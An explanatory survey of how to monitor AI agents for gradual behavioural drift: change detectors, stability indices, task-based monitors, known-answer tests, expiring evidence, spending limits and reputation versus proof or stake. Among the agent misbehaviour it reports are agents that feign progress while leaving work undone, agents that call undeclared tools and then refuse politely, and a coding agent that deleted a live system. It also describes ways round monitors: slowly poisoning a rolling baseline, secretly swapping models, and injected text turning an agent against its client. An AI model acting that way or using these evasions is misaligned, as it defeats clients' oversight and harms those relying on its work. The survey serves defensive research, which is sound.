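ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007), works without knowing the agent's normal failure rate or guessing the new one. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would probably explain, it discards the older part. While the agent's behaviour stays the same, the window keeps growing and the estimate of the failure rate gets steadier.

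This flexibility makes detection slower. For the agent with 1,000 earlier tasks, ADWIN with its error setting at 5 per cent would make its first cut about 210 tasks after the decline begins, roughly twice as long as CUSUM takes. The comparison isn't exact, because ADWIN also limits false alarms more strictly than CUSUM does.

Ruohomaa, Hankalahti and Kutvonen apply a similar idea to reputation in *Detecting and Reacting to Changes in Reputation Flows* (2011). They divide a service's record into epochs, each with consistent behaviour, and start a new epoch when the behaviour changes. A client can then judge the service by its current epoch, so that years of earlier good reports don't outweigh recent behaviour. However, a new epoch begins with almost no evidence. The detector also needs to restart. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* notes that after an alarm, guarantees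 based on the old behaviour may have to be suspended and rebuilt.

### How small a change can show

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple alarm on a recent average can catch. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the drop must be at least

(1.64 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) / √n

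Here n is the number of recent results, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the values of √(p(1 − p)) when p is the success rate before and after the change, respectively. For an agent that starts with a 98 per cent success rate, 100 results can reveal a drop of about 4.4 percentage points, and 1,000 results can reveal a drop of about 1.2 points.

For a model with 80 per cent accuracy and only 20 results, the smallest drop in accuracy that a monitor can reliably detect is 24 points. If the monitor checks 67 times instead of once and keeps the same overall risk of a false alarm, this rises to 38 points. Pooling results from 18 conversations lowers the figure for a single check to about 5 points, which is another reason for clients to share their reports.

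### Many measures in one index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) combines 12 measures of an agent team's behaviour into an Agent Stability Index. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change from the baseline.

| Group | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of answers, steps of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | Which tools the agents use, in what order, with what settings |
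| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, messages needed to hand over a task, division of roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new types of error, how often people intervene |

The first 20 interactions form the baseline. Rath computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

All the data come from simulations of 847 workflows, although the paper's limitations section says they come from enterprise applications in financial services. In the simulations, the index first fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and agents that drifted completed 50.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable ones. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they aren't evidence of how often real agents drift.

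The design has two weaknesses that don't depend on the data. Twenty interactions are too few to set a baseline for rare events, since an agent that fails 2 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of no failures in 20 tasks. The weighted average also dilutes changes. Each tool measure counts for a twelfth of the index, so a complete change in the choice of tools alone would lower an index of 0.94 only to about 0.86. An agent that began to open payroll files would stay well above the alarm level. Separate alarms for the most sensitive features would avoid this, but would produce more false alarms.

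### Recent quality against long-run quality

The cumulative average is a useful baseline because it responds slowly to a decline. At the end of the fall from 98 to 78 per cent, the agent with 1,000 earlier tasks had a cumulative average of 96.3 per cent. An exponentially weighted average with a decay factor of 0.9 would be about 79 per cent. The ratio of the weighted average to the cumulative average is 0.82, whereas for a steady agent it would stay close to 1.

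Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, use such a ratio for groups of language-model agents that answer the same question and have their answers combined. Each answer gets a quality score based on the other agents' answers and the judgement of a small language model. MiniRep keeps a long-term average of each agent's quality and a recent one, which falls faster than it rises. One of the factors in the agent's voting weight is

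(recent quality / long-term quality)^1.5

with the ratio capped at 1, so that an improving agent gets no bonus from it. Suppose that both averages are 0.9 after 100 tasks, and the agent then gives five answers of quality 0.6. The recent average falls to 0.65 and the long-term one to 0.89, and this factor cuts the agent's weight by 37 per cent. (TrustGuard's change term compares present with past in a similar way.)

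MiniRep also compares agents with their peers. It measures how far an agent's quality lies below the group's median, ignoring the first 0.05, and stores a slow average of this gap as a baseline. The baseline stops updating if the recent gap exceeds it by 0.05 or more, so a suspected attacker can't quickly make its bad answers count as normal. But a patient attacker can stay below that limit, because the baseline follows a steadily growing gap with a lag of about 200 tasks. If an agent falls behind its peers by another 0.01 every hundred tasks, its gap settles at about 0.02 above the baseline, and the risk measure stays at zero until that difference passes 0.025. Other parts of MiniRep would eventually respond, including a comparison with the agent's own past best.

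Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Under attack, MiniRep answered 61.95 per cent of competition mathematics questions correctly, compared with 54.37 per cent for the best of seven other methods. On programming tasks it was only 0.2 points ahead. In some attacks, the malicious agents built up a good reputation by behaving well for 30 tasks before turning bad. In the eight programming tests of this kind, MiniRep beat the best alternative by one to three points in five and tied in two.

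These attacks start abruptly, so they provide little evidence about gradual drift. The results also don't isolate the benefit of the ratio, because Zhang and colleagues compare complete systems and MiniRep inspects each answer before counting its vote.

### Behavioural fingerprints

A baseline can also help check whether the software behind a name is still the same. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-layer identity for agents: a fingerprint of the model itself, a behavioural fingerprint built from measurements of its performance over time, a cryptographic identity, and a link to the person responsible. If an operator registers a valid identity, earns a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model, the behavioural layer is meant to expose the swap without relying on whoever certified the model.

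The idea works best when the new model behaves very differently from the old one. Any fingerprint must allow for some normal variation, and a closely related model may fall within that range. The substitution tests on rented models had this problem with earlier releases of the advertised model.

### The assigned task as a baseline

In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) compare an agent's actions with the task its user authorised, rather than with its past behaviour. An agent might read files it was never asked to read, or keep working after finishing the task, even though each step looks reasonable by itself.

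The researchers first tried to find such drift by examining single steps, using nine measures and three language models. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a random drifting example as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and the best of the 27 combinations reached 73.49 per cent. They then had language models score whole sequences of actions on whether the agent stayed within its role, pursued the assigned goal and relied on proper evidence. This raised the AUC to between 97 and 99 per cent on the same sequences.

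Their monitor applies these three questions while the agent is still working. A language model describes each step in a fixed format, and ordinary code calculates deviations from the descriptions and adds them up, giving less weight to older ones. Several small deviations can therefore trigger an alarm together, much as failures do in CUSUM.

The main test used 248 sequences of about eight steps, drawn from desktop tasks, financial questions and queries to a medical database. Eighty were harmless, 81 drifted away from the task at a known step, and 87 showed what He and colleagues call pseudo-consistency, in which an agent appears to make progress but relies on weak evidence, leaves required work undone or continues after the task is complete. With the two larger of the three models tested, the monitor's F1 score for ordinary drift was above 93 per cent on every benchmark. An F1 score is high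 only if the monitor catches most of the drift and most of its alarms are correct. The monitor raised no alarm on at least 95.8 per cent of harmless sequences. For pseudo-consistency, the median F1 score was 18.2 per cent, and individual results ranged from 0 to 98.4 per cent.

The monitor did best on pseudo-consistency in desktop tasks, where a finished task usually leaves a visible result. When an agent only reads documents and reports a conclusion, careful checking and empty checking look much alike. He and colleagues argue that changing the alarm level can't fix this, because the record lacks the evidence needed to tell them apart.

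Using the task as the baseline removes the need for a good reference period, and the baseline doesn't become outdated. However, this method requires access to the agent's steps, which clients of an outside agent rarely have. It also measures drift from the task rather than from the agent's past behaviour, so an invoice agent that stays on task but misreads a few more tax codes each month might pass every time.

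### When the reference period is already bad

An agent's own history is a good baseline only if the agent behaved well during that period. If the invoice agent approved its first 1,000 invoices without reading them, the detector would treat that as normal and raise an alarm when the agent started reading them.

In Şenol's experiments, three language models each held 30 conversations of 100 turns that required them to track a budget, an inventory or something similar. When the models worked from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60 per cent in the first five turns to about 10 per cent after turn 20, even where the questions never became harder. A monitor that used the first 20 turns as its baseline would have recorded this collapse as normal behaviour.

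Şenol measured how similar GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question were. Their similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61 to 8 per cent, because the model had settled on a wrong interpretation of the situation and kept reasoning from it. An index that rewards consistency could therefore rate an agent as more stable while its answers get worse.

Şenol then prevented the collapse by replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state, and tested whether detectors could find deliberate increases in difficulty. CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 changes with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A revised version, which used the first 30 turns as a fixed baseline, caught 14 of 18 with Llama. Its alarm level was set using GPT-4o-mini, where it raised no false alarms in 12 conversations, but it raised false alarms in 3 of 12 with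 Llama. A level that suits one agent may therefore be wrong for another. The models were not the strongest available and the conversations were short, so these results show the risk of relying on small samples more than they show how well CUSUM works.

### Baselines that follow the agent

A continuously updated baseline stays current, but it also shifts with slow drift in the agent's behaviour. Suppose a client compares the latest 200 tasks with the 1,000 before them and raises an alarm at a difference of three percentage points, about three times the spread that chance produces. The midpoints of the two periods are 600 tasks apart, so if the failure rate rises by 0.2 points per 100 tasks, the expected difference stays at 1.2 points, even after the failure rate has gone from 2 to 20 per cent. Against a fixed baseline, the expected difference would reach three points after about 1,600 tasks.

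An attacker can exploit this. *ANTIDOTE* (2009), by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, studies the problem in computer networks. It considers a detector that relearns normal traffic each week, and an attacker who adds a little more junk traffic every week until the detector accepts enough of it to miss a real attack. The paper calls this the "boiling frog" strategy.

In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), Kloft and Laskov analysed how fast an attacker can move a detector that flags anything further than a distance R from the average of past data. The attacker's best plan is to keep placing new observations just inside the limit. If the average covers all n past observations, the next one moves it by R/(n + 1), and k of them move it by about

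R × ln((n + k)/n)

Moving an average of 1,000 observations by 5R takes about 147,000 more observations. If the detector instead gives every new observation a fixed weight of 1 in 1,000, each one moves the average by R/1,000, and 5,000 are enough. Because a cumulative average never discounts old observations, a cumulative baseline is hard to poison, but a cumulative score is also slow to show a decline.

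Kloft and Laskov also show that the attack becomes much harder when the attacker controls only part of the data. In a network, other people's traffic limits how far the attacker can shift the average. An agent produces all the behaviour in its own baseline, so it faces no such limit.

### Baselines that go stale

An attacker can't move a fixed baseline in this way, but the baseline becomes outdated when the agent's work or tools change for good reasons. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or face changing inputs.

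Improvements can also trigger alarms. Most distance measures ignore direction, so an agent that starts checking bank details twice looks as suspicious as one that stops checking them. If clients react to every alarm, operators have a reason to delay useful upgrades. Counting only failures avoids this but can hide a later decline. If an upgrade cuts the invoice agent's failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the rate could later quadruple and still match the old baseline.

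People can update a baseline selectively. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system that checks for drift by comparing prompts with stored examples of good and bad patterns, has users mark each alert as right or wrong. It uses their answers to propose a new set of examples, then runs the full evaluation on both the old and new sets to avoid making the detector worse without anyone noticing. This is safer than automatic updating, but it depends on people recognising a gradual decline from single alerts.

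### Many features and many agents

Each extra measure adds another chance of a false alarm. If 12 independent measures each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one is 46 per cent. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* may raise a false alarm on up to 4.2 per cent of harmless tasks. If one task in 1,000 drifts, there could be about 42 false alarms for each real case.

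The number of agents matters in the same way. In a market with 1,000 agents that each complete 100 tasks a day, CUSUM at level 5 would produce about 20 false alarms daily even if no agent changed. Raising the level to 8 would cut this to about one, and the alarm for the agent in the running example would come after about 127 tasks instead of 107. For failures that clients see and report, this fixes the problem with little added delay. It helps less with rare harms, because each agent produces too few of them to reach any sensible level.

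### Fixed, rolling and peer-group baselines

| Situation | Fixed baseline | Rolling baseline | Peer-group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent slowly gets worse | Shows it once the total change is large enough | Absorbs it if it is slow enough | Shows it as the agent falls behind |
| The work gets harder for everyone | Raises a misleading alarm | Raises an alarm only if the change is fast | Mostly cancels it out |
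| All agents get worse together | Shows it | Absorbs it if it is slow enough | Misses it |
| The agent improves | May raise an alarm until someone replaces the baseline | Adjusts by itself | Depends on whether the comparison has a direction |

A rolling baseline is convenient for detecting abrupt changes but poor for detecting gradual drift, because it adjusts to each small step. A fixed baseline is the better main reference. Comparison with peers adds information that the agent's own history can't provide. If an agent falls from 98 to 90 per cent while similar agents fall from 97 to 89, the likely cause is harder work or a model they share. If the others stay at 97, the cause probably lies with the agent. The peers must do comparable work, which is easy to arrange when ten agents answer the same question but much harder in an open market.

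A client still has to update a fixed baseline when it accepts an upgrade the operator has announced, but it should also keep the original. If ten upgrades each lower the agent's performance by one percentage point, each might look acceptable compared with the previous version, while a comparison with the original baseline would show the ten-point drop.

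## Re-testing agents and limiting what a good score permits

Scores and change detectors depend on feedback from ordinary work to reveal a decline, and that feedback is often missing or false. A client can instead test the agent, and limit its own losses in case the tests miss something. It also helps to stop counting evidence about a version of the agent that no longer exists.

### Evidence with an expiry date

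The agent cards that Mittal examined have no field for a claim's expiry date. The paper proposes adding one as part of a "trust layer", a set of optional fields and records on top of MCP and A2A. Besides listing a skill, a card might state that the agent performs it correctly about 91 per cent of the time on a named benchmark of a given size and date, using a particular version of its software, and that the claim is valid for thirty days. After that, callers discount the claim or check it again. A new software version invalidates the earlier evidence immediately, and the agent has to provide new evidence.

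A caller can check a claim by sending a task whose answer it already knows. It can also rely on an attestation, a signed report from a third party that has tested the agent. An operator could bribe the tester, so Mittal wants testers to publish their tests and transcripts in a public log so that anyone can repeat the tests. A caller that trusts no tester can run its own tests, though this takes more resources.

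Testing can also make it unprofitable to overstate an agent's quality. Let g be what a poor agent gains when callers take it for a good one, t the cost to a good agent of passing the tests, and c the extra cost to a poor agent of passing them. Mittal proves that callers can tell the two apart only if

t ≤ g and c > g − t

If recognition is worth $100 a month and a good agent spends $20 to pass, passing must cost a poor agent over $80 more than that, or the poor agent will profit from faking quality.

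In Mittal's simulation, agents succeeded 92 per cent of the time if their operators had invested in quality and 55 per cent if they hadn't. Callers were soon getting a success rate of 55 per cent without the trust layer, and close to 92 per cent with it. Mittal stresses that these numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence about real markets. The proof also treats each agent as permanently good or permanently poor. An agent that passed and then slowly got worse would keep its credential until it expired.

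### When nobody announces the change

Discarding old evidence at each new version works only if somebody reports the new version, and an operator who reports one loses the agent's record. RNWY, a service that publishes trust scores for agents, compares such an agent to a traveller whose new passport has no stamps or visa history. Operators therefore have a reason to hide updates or to leave a faulty agent as it is. They would lose less by reporting an update if old evidence were given less weight instead of being discarded.

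Cyberpaisa's *ERC-8172* addresses the problem of operators changing an agent just after it has passed a check. ERC-8004 lets the owner replace the link to an agent's description file at any moment. ERC-8172, an optional extension, requires the owner to announce a new link and wait for a cooldown period before it takes effect. During that period, clients and monitoring services can react, and the owner can cancel the change.

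*The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026), a post on the blog of a blockchain monitoring tool, describes the proposal in more detail. The announcement includes the new link, so a client could inspect the new version, and perhaps test it, before it takes over. A cooldown of 300 blocks lasts about an hour on Ethereum, but the proposal sets no minimum, so a registry could choose zero. The proposal also covers only the link. Antoine overstates the problem in writing that ERC-8004 gives no standard notice of changes. Ethereum's text of the standard defines a public event for changes to an agent's on-chain metadata, though this event accompanies the change rather than preceding it.

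None of this helps if the operator keeps the same link and replaces the model behind the agent's address. ERC-8004 also lets the link point to an ordinary web page, which the owner can edit without changing the link. An operator also can't announce an update that its model provider made without telling it. Audits for model substitution might expose the swap, but clients often can't run them.

A time limit still works in these cases. If evidence expires after 30 days and the agent changes on a random day, the old evidence remains valid for another 15 days on average. For an agent that handles 100 invoices a day and whose success rate drops from 98 to 90 per cent, that means about 120 extra errors for clients before the evidence expires.

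### Enough tasks to notice a fall from 98 to 90 per cent

Suppose a client mixes invoices with known answers into the agent's ordinary work and counts the failures. The test invoices have to resemble real ones and be new to the agent, or the results won't say much about the work clients pay for. The client also has to choose how many failures should raise an alarm:

| Test tasks | Failures that raise an alarm | Chance of flagging an agent still at 98% | Chance of catching an agent now at 90% |
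|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or more | 1.6% | 26% |
| 42 | 3 or more | 5.2% | 80% |
| 100 | 6 or more | 1.5% | 94% |
| 200 | 10 or more | 0.7% | 99.6% |

Ten tasks are far too few. About 40 are enough for a client who can accept missing one decline in five, and 100 is a better choice for most clients. The client could feed each result into a change detector instead of testing in batches. CUSUM with the settings used earlier would need a little under 60 test tasks on average.

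These numbers don't depend on the length of the agent's record, which is an advantage over a cumulative score, but they take time to collect. If one task in 20 is a test, 100 tests take 2,000 tasks, so a client who suspects a change should run all 100 at once.

Tests are most valuable for rare harms, because the client can choose tasks that seldom come up in ordinary work. Suppose one invoice in 500 carries a forged account number, and the agent used to miss 5 per cent of the forgeries but now misses half. In ordinary work, its misses have risen from 1 in 10,000 invoices to 1 in 1,000, and it would take about 3,000 invoices for the change to show. A test of ten forged invoices, with an alarm at three or more misses, would catch the change about 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flag an unchanged agent about 1 per cent of the time. However, someone has to think of the harm before testing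 for it.

### What testing costs and how often to do it

Most of the cost of testing an agent comes from establishing the right answers. Suppose a bookkeeper's time costs $3 for each test invoice and the agent charges 20 cents. A round of 100 tests then costs $320.

Now suppose the agent handles 100 invoices a day, and that a fall from 98 to 90 per cent happens about once in 300 days. The fall adds eight errors a day, and if each costs $20, the clients lose $160 a day. With a round of tests every τ days, the average daily cost of testing and of undetected errors is

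320/τ + (1/300) × 160 × τ/2

Frequent testing raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when

τ = √(2 × 320 × 300 / 160) ≈ 35 days

An agent with a quarter of the work would need testing half as often, about every 69 days. The formula assumes that each round of tests catches the decline and that nobody notices it sooner, so the best interval is probably somewhat different.

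A client with five invoices a day would lose $8 a day from the same fall, and could justify a $320 test only about every five months. The main practical argument for attestations is that they let clients share the cost of testing. If 20 such clients share the test, each pays $16 and they can run it every 35 days.

### Tool use compared with the agent card

Known-answer tasks measure an agent's results, while AgentTrust, an open-source tool described in Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), tests whether the agent stays within the skills listed on its card. The tool reads the card and writes test requests based on it. For example, an agent that looks up current weather should answer a question about today's weather in Paris and refuse to schedule a meeting. It should also refuse a related question outside that skill, such as how much snow fell in Boston last winter.

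A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. If the operator allows access to the agent's logs, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called, and the log can override the reply:

- If the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, its score for that request is halved.
- If it used an undeclared tool, the score is zero, and a single such call also reduces the agent's overall trust score to zero.
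- If it answered a weather question from memory without looking anything up, the score for that request is zero too.

Some agents refuse politely after calling a tool they never declared. A client who saw only the text would give them full marks.

This approach suits the invoice agent that starts to open payroll files, a change that client ratings would miss. But it works only if the agent opens the files during a test. If the agent does so on one task in 100, a round of 50 requests has only about a 40 per cent chance of revealing it. An operator could also avoid violations by declaring every skill it can think of.

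Red Hat acknowledges that AgentTrust tests only single exchanges, so it wouldn't show goal drift in a long session. The scoring model may share the agent's blind spots, and an agent with dozens of tools may have legitimate ones that no test request uses. Red Hat gives no error rates for AgentTrust.

Some proposals would build repeated tests into a public score. Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, proposes a score for agents in marketplaces, and *SwarmScore V2 Canary* (2026) adds regular tests of whether an agent refuses harmful requests. After a major model update, the score would be provisional for 30 days. Both papers are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They are works in progress and have no standing as standards. The scoring also needs work, because an agent can get a safety score after ten tests, and one that complies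 with a tenth of harmful requests would have a 35 per cent chance of passing them all. The draft's worked example gives a score of 75 out of 100, but its formula gives 89.

### Random checks that never fall to zero

Mittal points out that callers can save money by skipping tests for agents they already trust. For gradual drift this is a bad bargain, because a trusted agent is the one whose decline an old record hides best. The paper's own estimate of deterrence shows the problem. If callers catch an overstated claim with probability p in each period, the operator's expected loss of future income is roughly

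p × g × δ/(1 − δ)

where δ is today's value of a dollar earned next period. With δ at 0.9, the loss exceeds the gain g when p is above 11 per cent. With no checks and no complaints, p is zero and the operator loses nothing.

A client should check a fixed number of tasks rather than a fixed percentage, because the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the volume of work. A hundred checks a month covers 1 per cent of the work for a client with 10,000 monthly invoices, and all of it for a client with 100. The client should pick the tasks at random, so that nobody can predict them, and also check every unusually large payment.

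Random checks discourage theft only when the sums are modest. Suppose a thief keeps G if nobody checks the payment, and otherwise returns the money and loses S in deposits and future business. Theft doesn't pay if the share of payments checked is above

G / (G + S)

A client can deter an operator with $9,000 to lose from stealing $1,000 by checking just over 10 per cent of payments. To deter a theft of $50,000, the client would have to check 85 per cent.

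### Limits that a good score cannot lift

Reducing G is often easier. A client could let the invoice agent release payments of up to $500 each without a signature, with a total limit of $5,000 until a person has checked a sample. The client can then lose at most $5,000 between checks, even if the agent's score is completely wrong. The total limit matters because a thief could split a large payment into small ones.

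Requiring signatures causes some delay and takes some human time. If 50 invoices a month exceed $500 and each signature takes two minutes, the client spends an hour and 40 minutes a month on them. That seems like little time for protection that doesn't depend on detecting anything.

A fixed limit would remove some of the extra freedom that Tomašev and colleagues' framework gives high-scoring agents, but a good score could still bring an agent more work within the limit. Ethereum's text for ERC-8004 similarly describes security in proportion to the value at stake, for tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. Stone's draft keeps at least 25 per cent of a payment in escrow, even for an agent with a perfect score.

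Software can enforce such limits too. NewsBTC's *Ethereum Proposal Targets Safer AI-Agent Wallets With Asset-Level Spending Limits* reports on an early draft in which the digital currency itself would apply spending caps, expiry dates and revocations to an agent's wallet. If someone tricked an agent into overspending, the payment would fail.

Permissions need limits of their own, because an agent can do serious harm without spending anything, as when Amazon's coding agent deleted a live system. IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), another working draft, reserves financial transactions and chains of delegation for agents that pass a verification step, such as proving control of a web domain, when their operators activate them. A good record alone isn't enough to get these permissions. But the domain check identifies who is behind the agent and doesn't test its behaviour, so a verified agent can still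 drift.

A stricter rule would require task-specific tests and a person's approval for each new permission. For example, the invoice agent would have to handle a set of genuine and forged change requests before it could change a supplier's bank details. The permission would expire along with the test results.

Limits don't improve the work itself. An agent that makes a hundred $20 mistakes a month stays within both of the payment limits above.

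### Repairing reputation or replacing it

Mittal wants to repair reputation with expiry dates and tests. Hu and Rong compare reputation with several other grounds for trust, including proof, stake and constraint, and would require proof and stake for high-impact actions, keeping reputation as a supplement. They argue that language models are easy to manipulate, so an attacker could turn a well-rated agent against its client in the middle of a job with text that the agent reads as an instruction. The client could not predict this from the agent's record.

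| Basis of trust | What it adds when an agent changes | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Shows how often varied work has gone well, including work that is hard to specify | Recent changes, and faults that clients don't notice |
| Proof | Can show which software ran, or that a calculation is correct | Work with no exact definition of a right answer, and harder tasks given to unchanged software |
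| Stake | Makes cheating expensive | Honest decline, and harm that nobody detects |
| Constraint | Limits the loss, whatever its cause | Poor work within the limits |

The best answer to undeclared changes is proof of which model ran. Some processors can sign a statement of which code they are running, so an operator couldn't swap the model without changing the statement. But an operator that rents its model would need the provider to supply the statement, and a client who knows that the same model ran still doesn't know whether it read the tax code correctly. Hu and Rong add that cryptographic proofs take a lot of computing power and don't show whether an agent's goals are sound.

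A stake is useful only to the extent that someone can show the agent deserves to lose it. In Ethereum's forum discussion of ERC-8004, one contributor argued that a stake without a way to verify work and settle disputes gives too little security for most applications. Hu and Rong also note that stakes can favour wealthy operators.

Somebody has to enforce the limits on an agent. In a system called SAGA, a central provider does this. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes SAGA as strong within one organisation, but notes that agents from different organisations would all have to trust the provider. Tight limits can also stop an agent from doing useful work, and software that confines an agent may have flaws.

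The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Mittal's design allows for stakes and Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. Neither has data from a working market, so the choice of mechanism has to depend on the kind of work. If a client can easily check a result, such as whether a payment reached the right account, checking the current task is better than relying on any score. With a contract summary, proof is hard to apply and the parties may never agree on whether the agent should lose its stake, so the client has to rely on the agent's record, tests of its own and limits on the damage the agent can do. Mittal concedes that where nobody can build a credible test, the problem may have no protocol-level solution.
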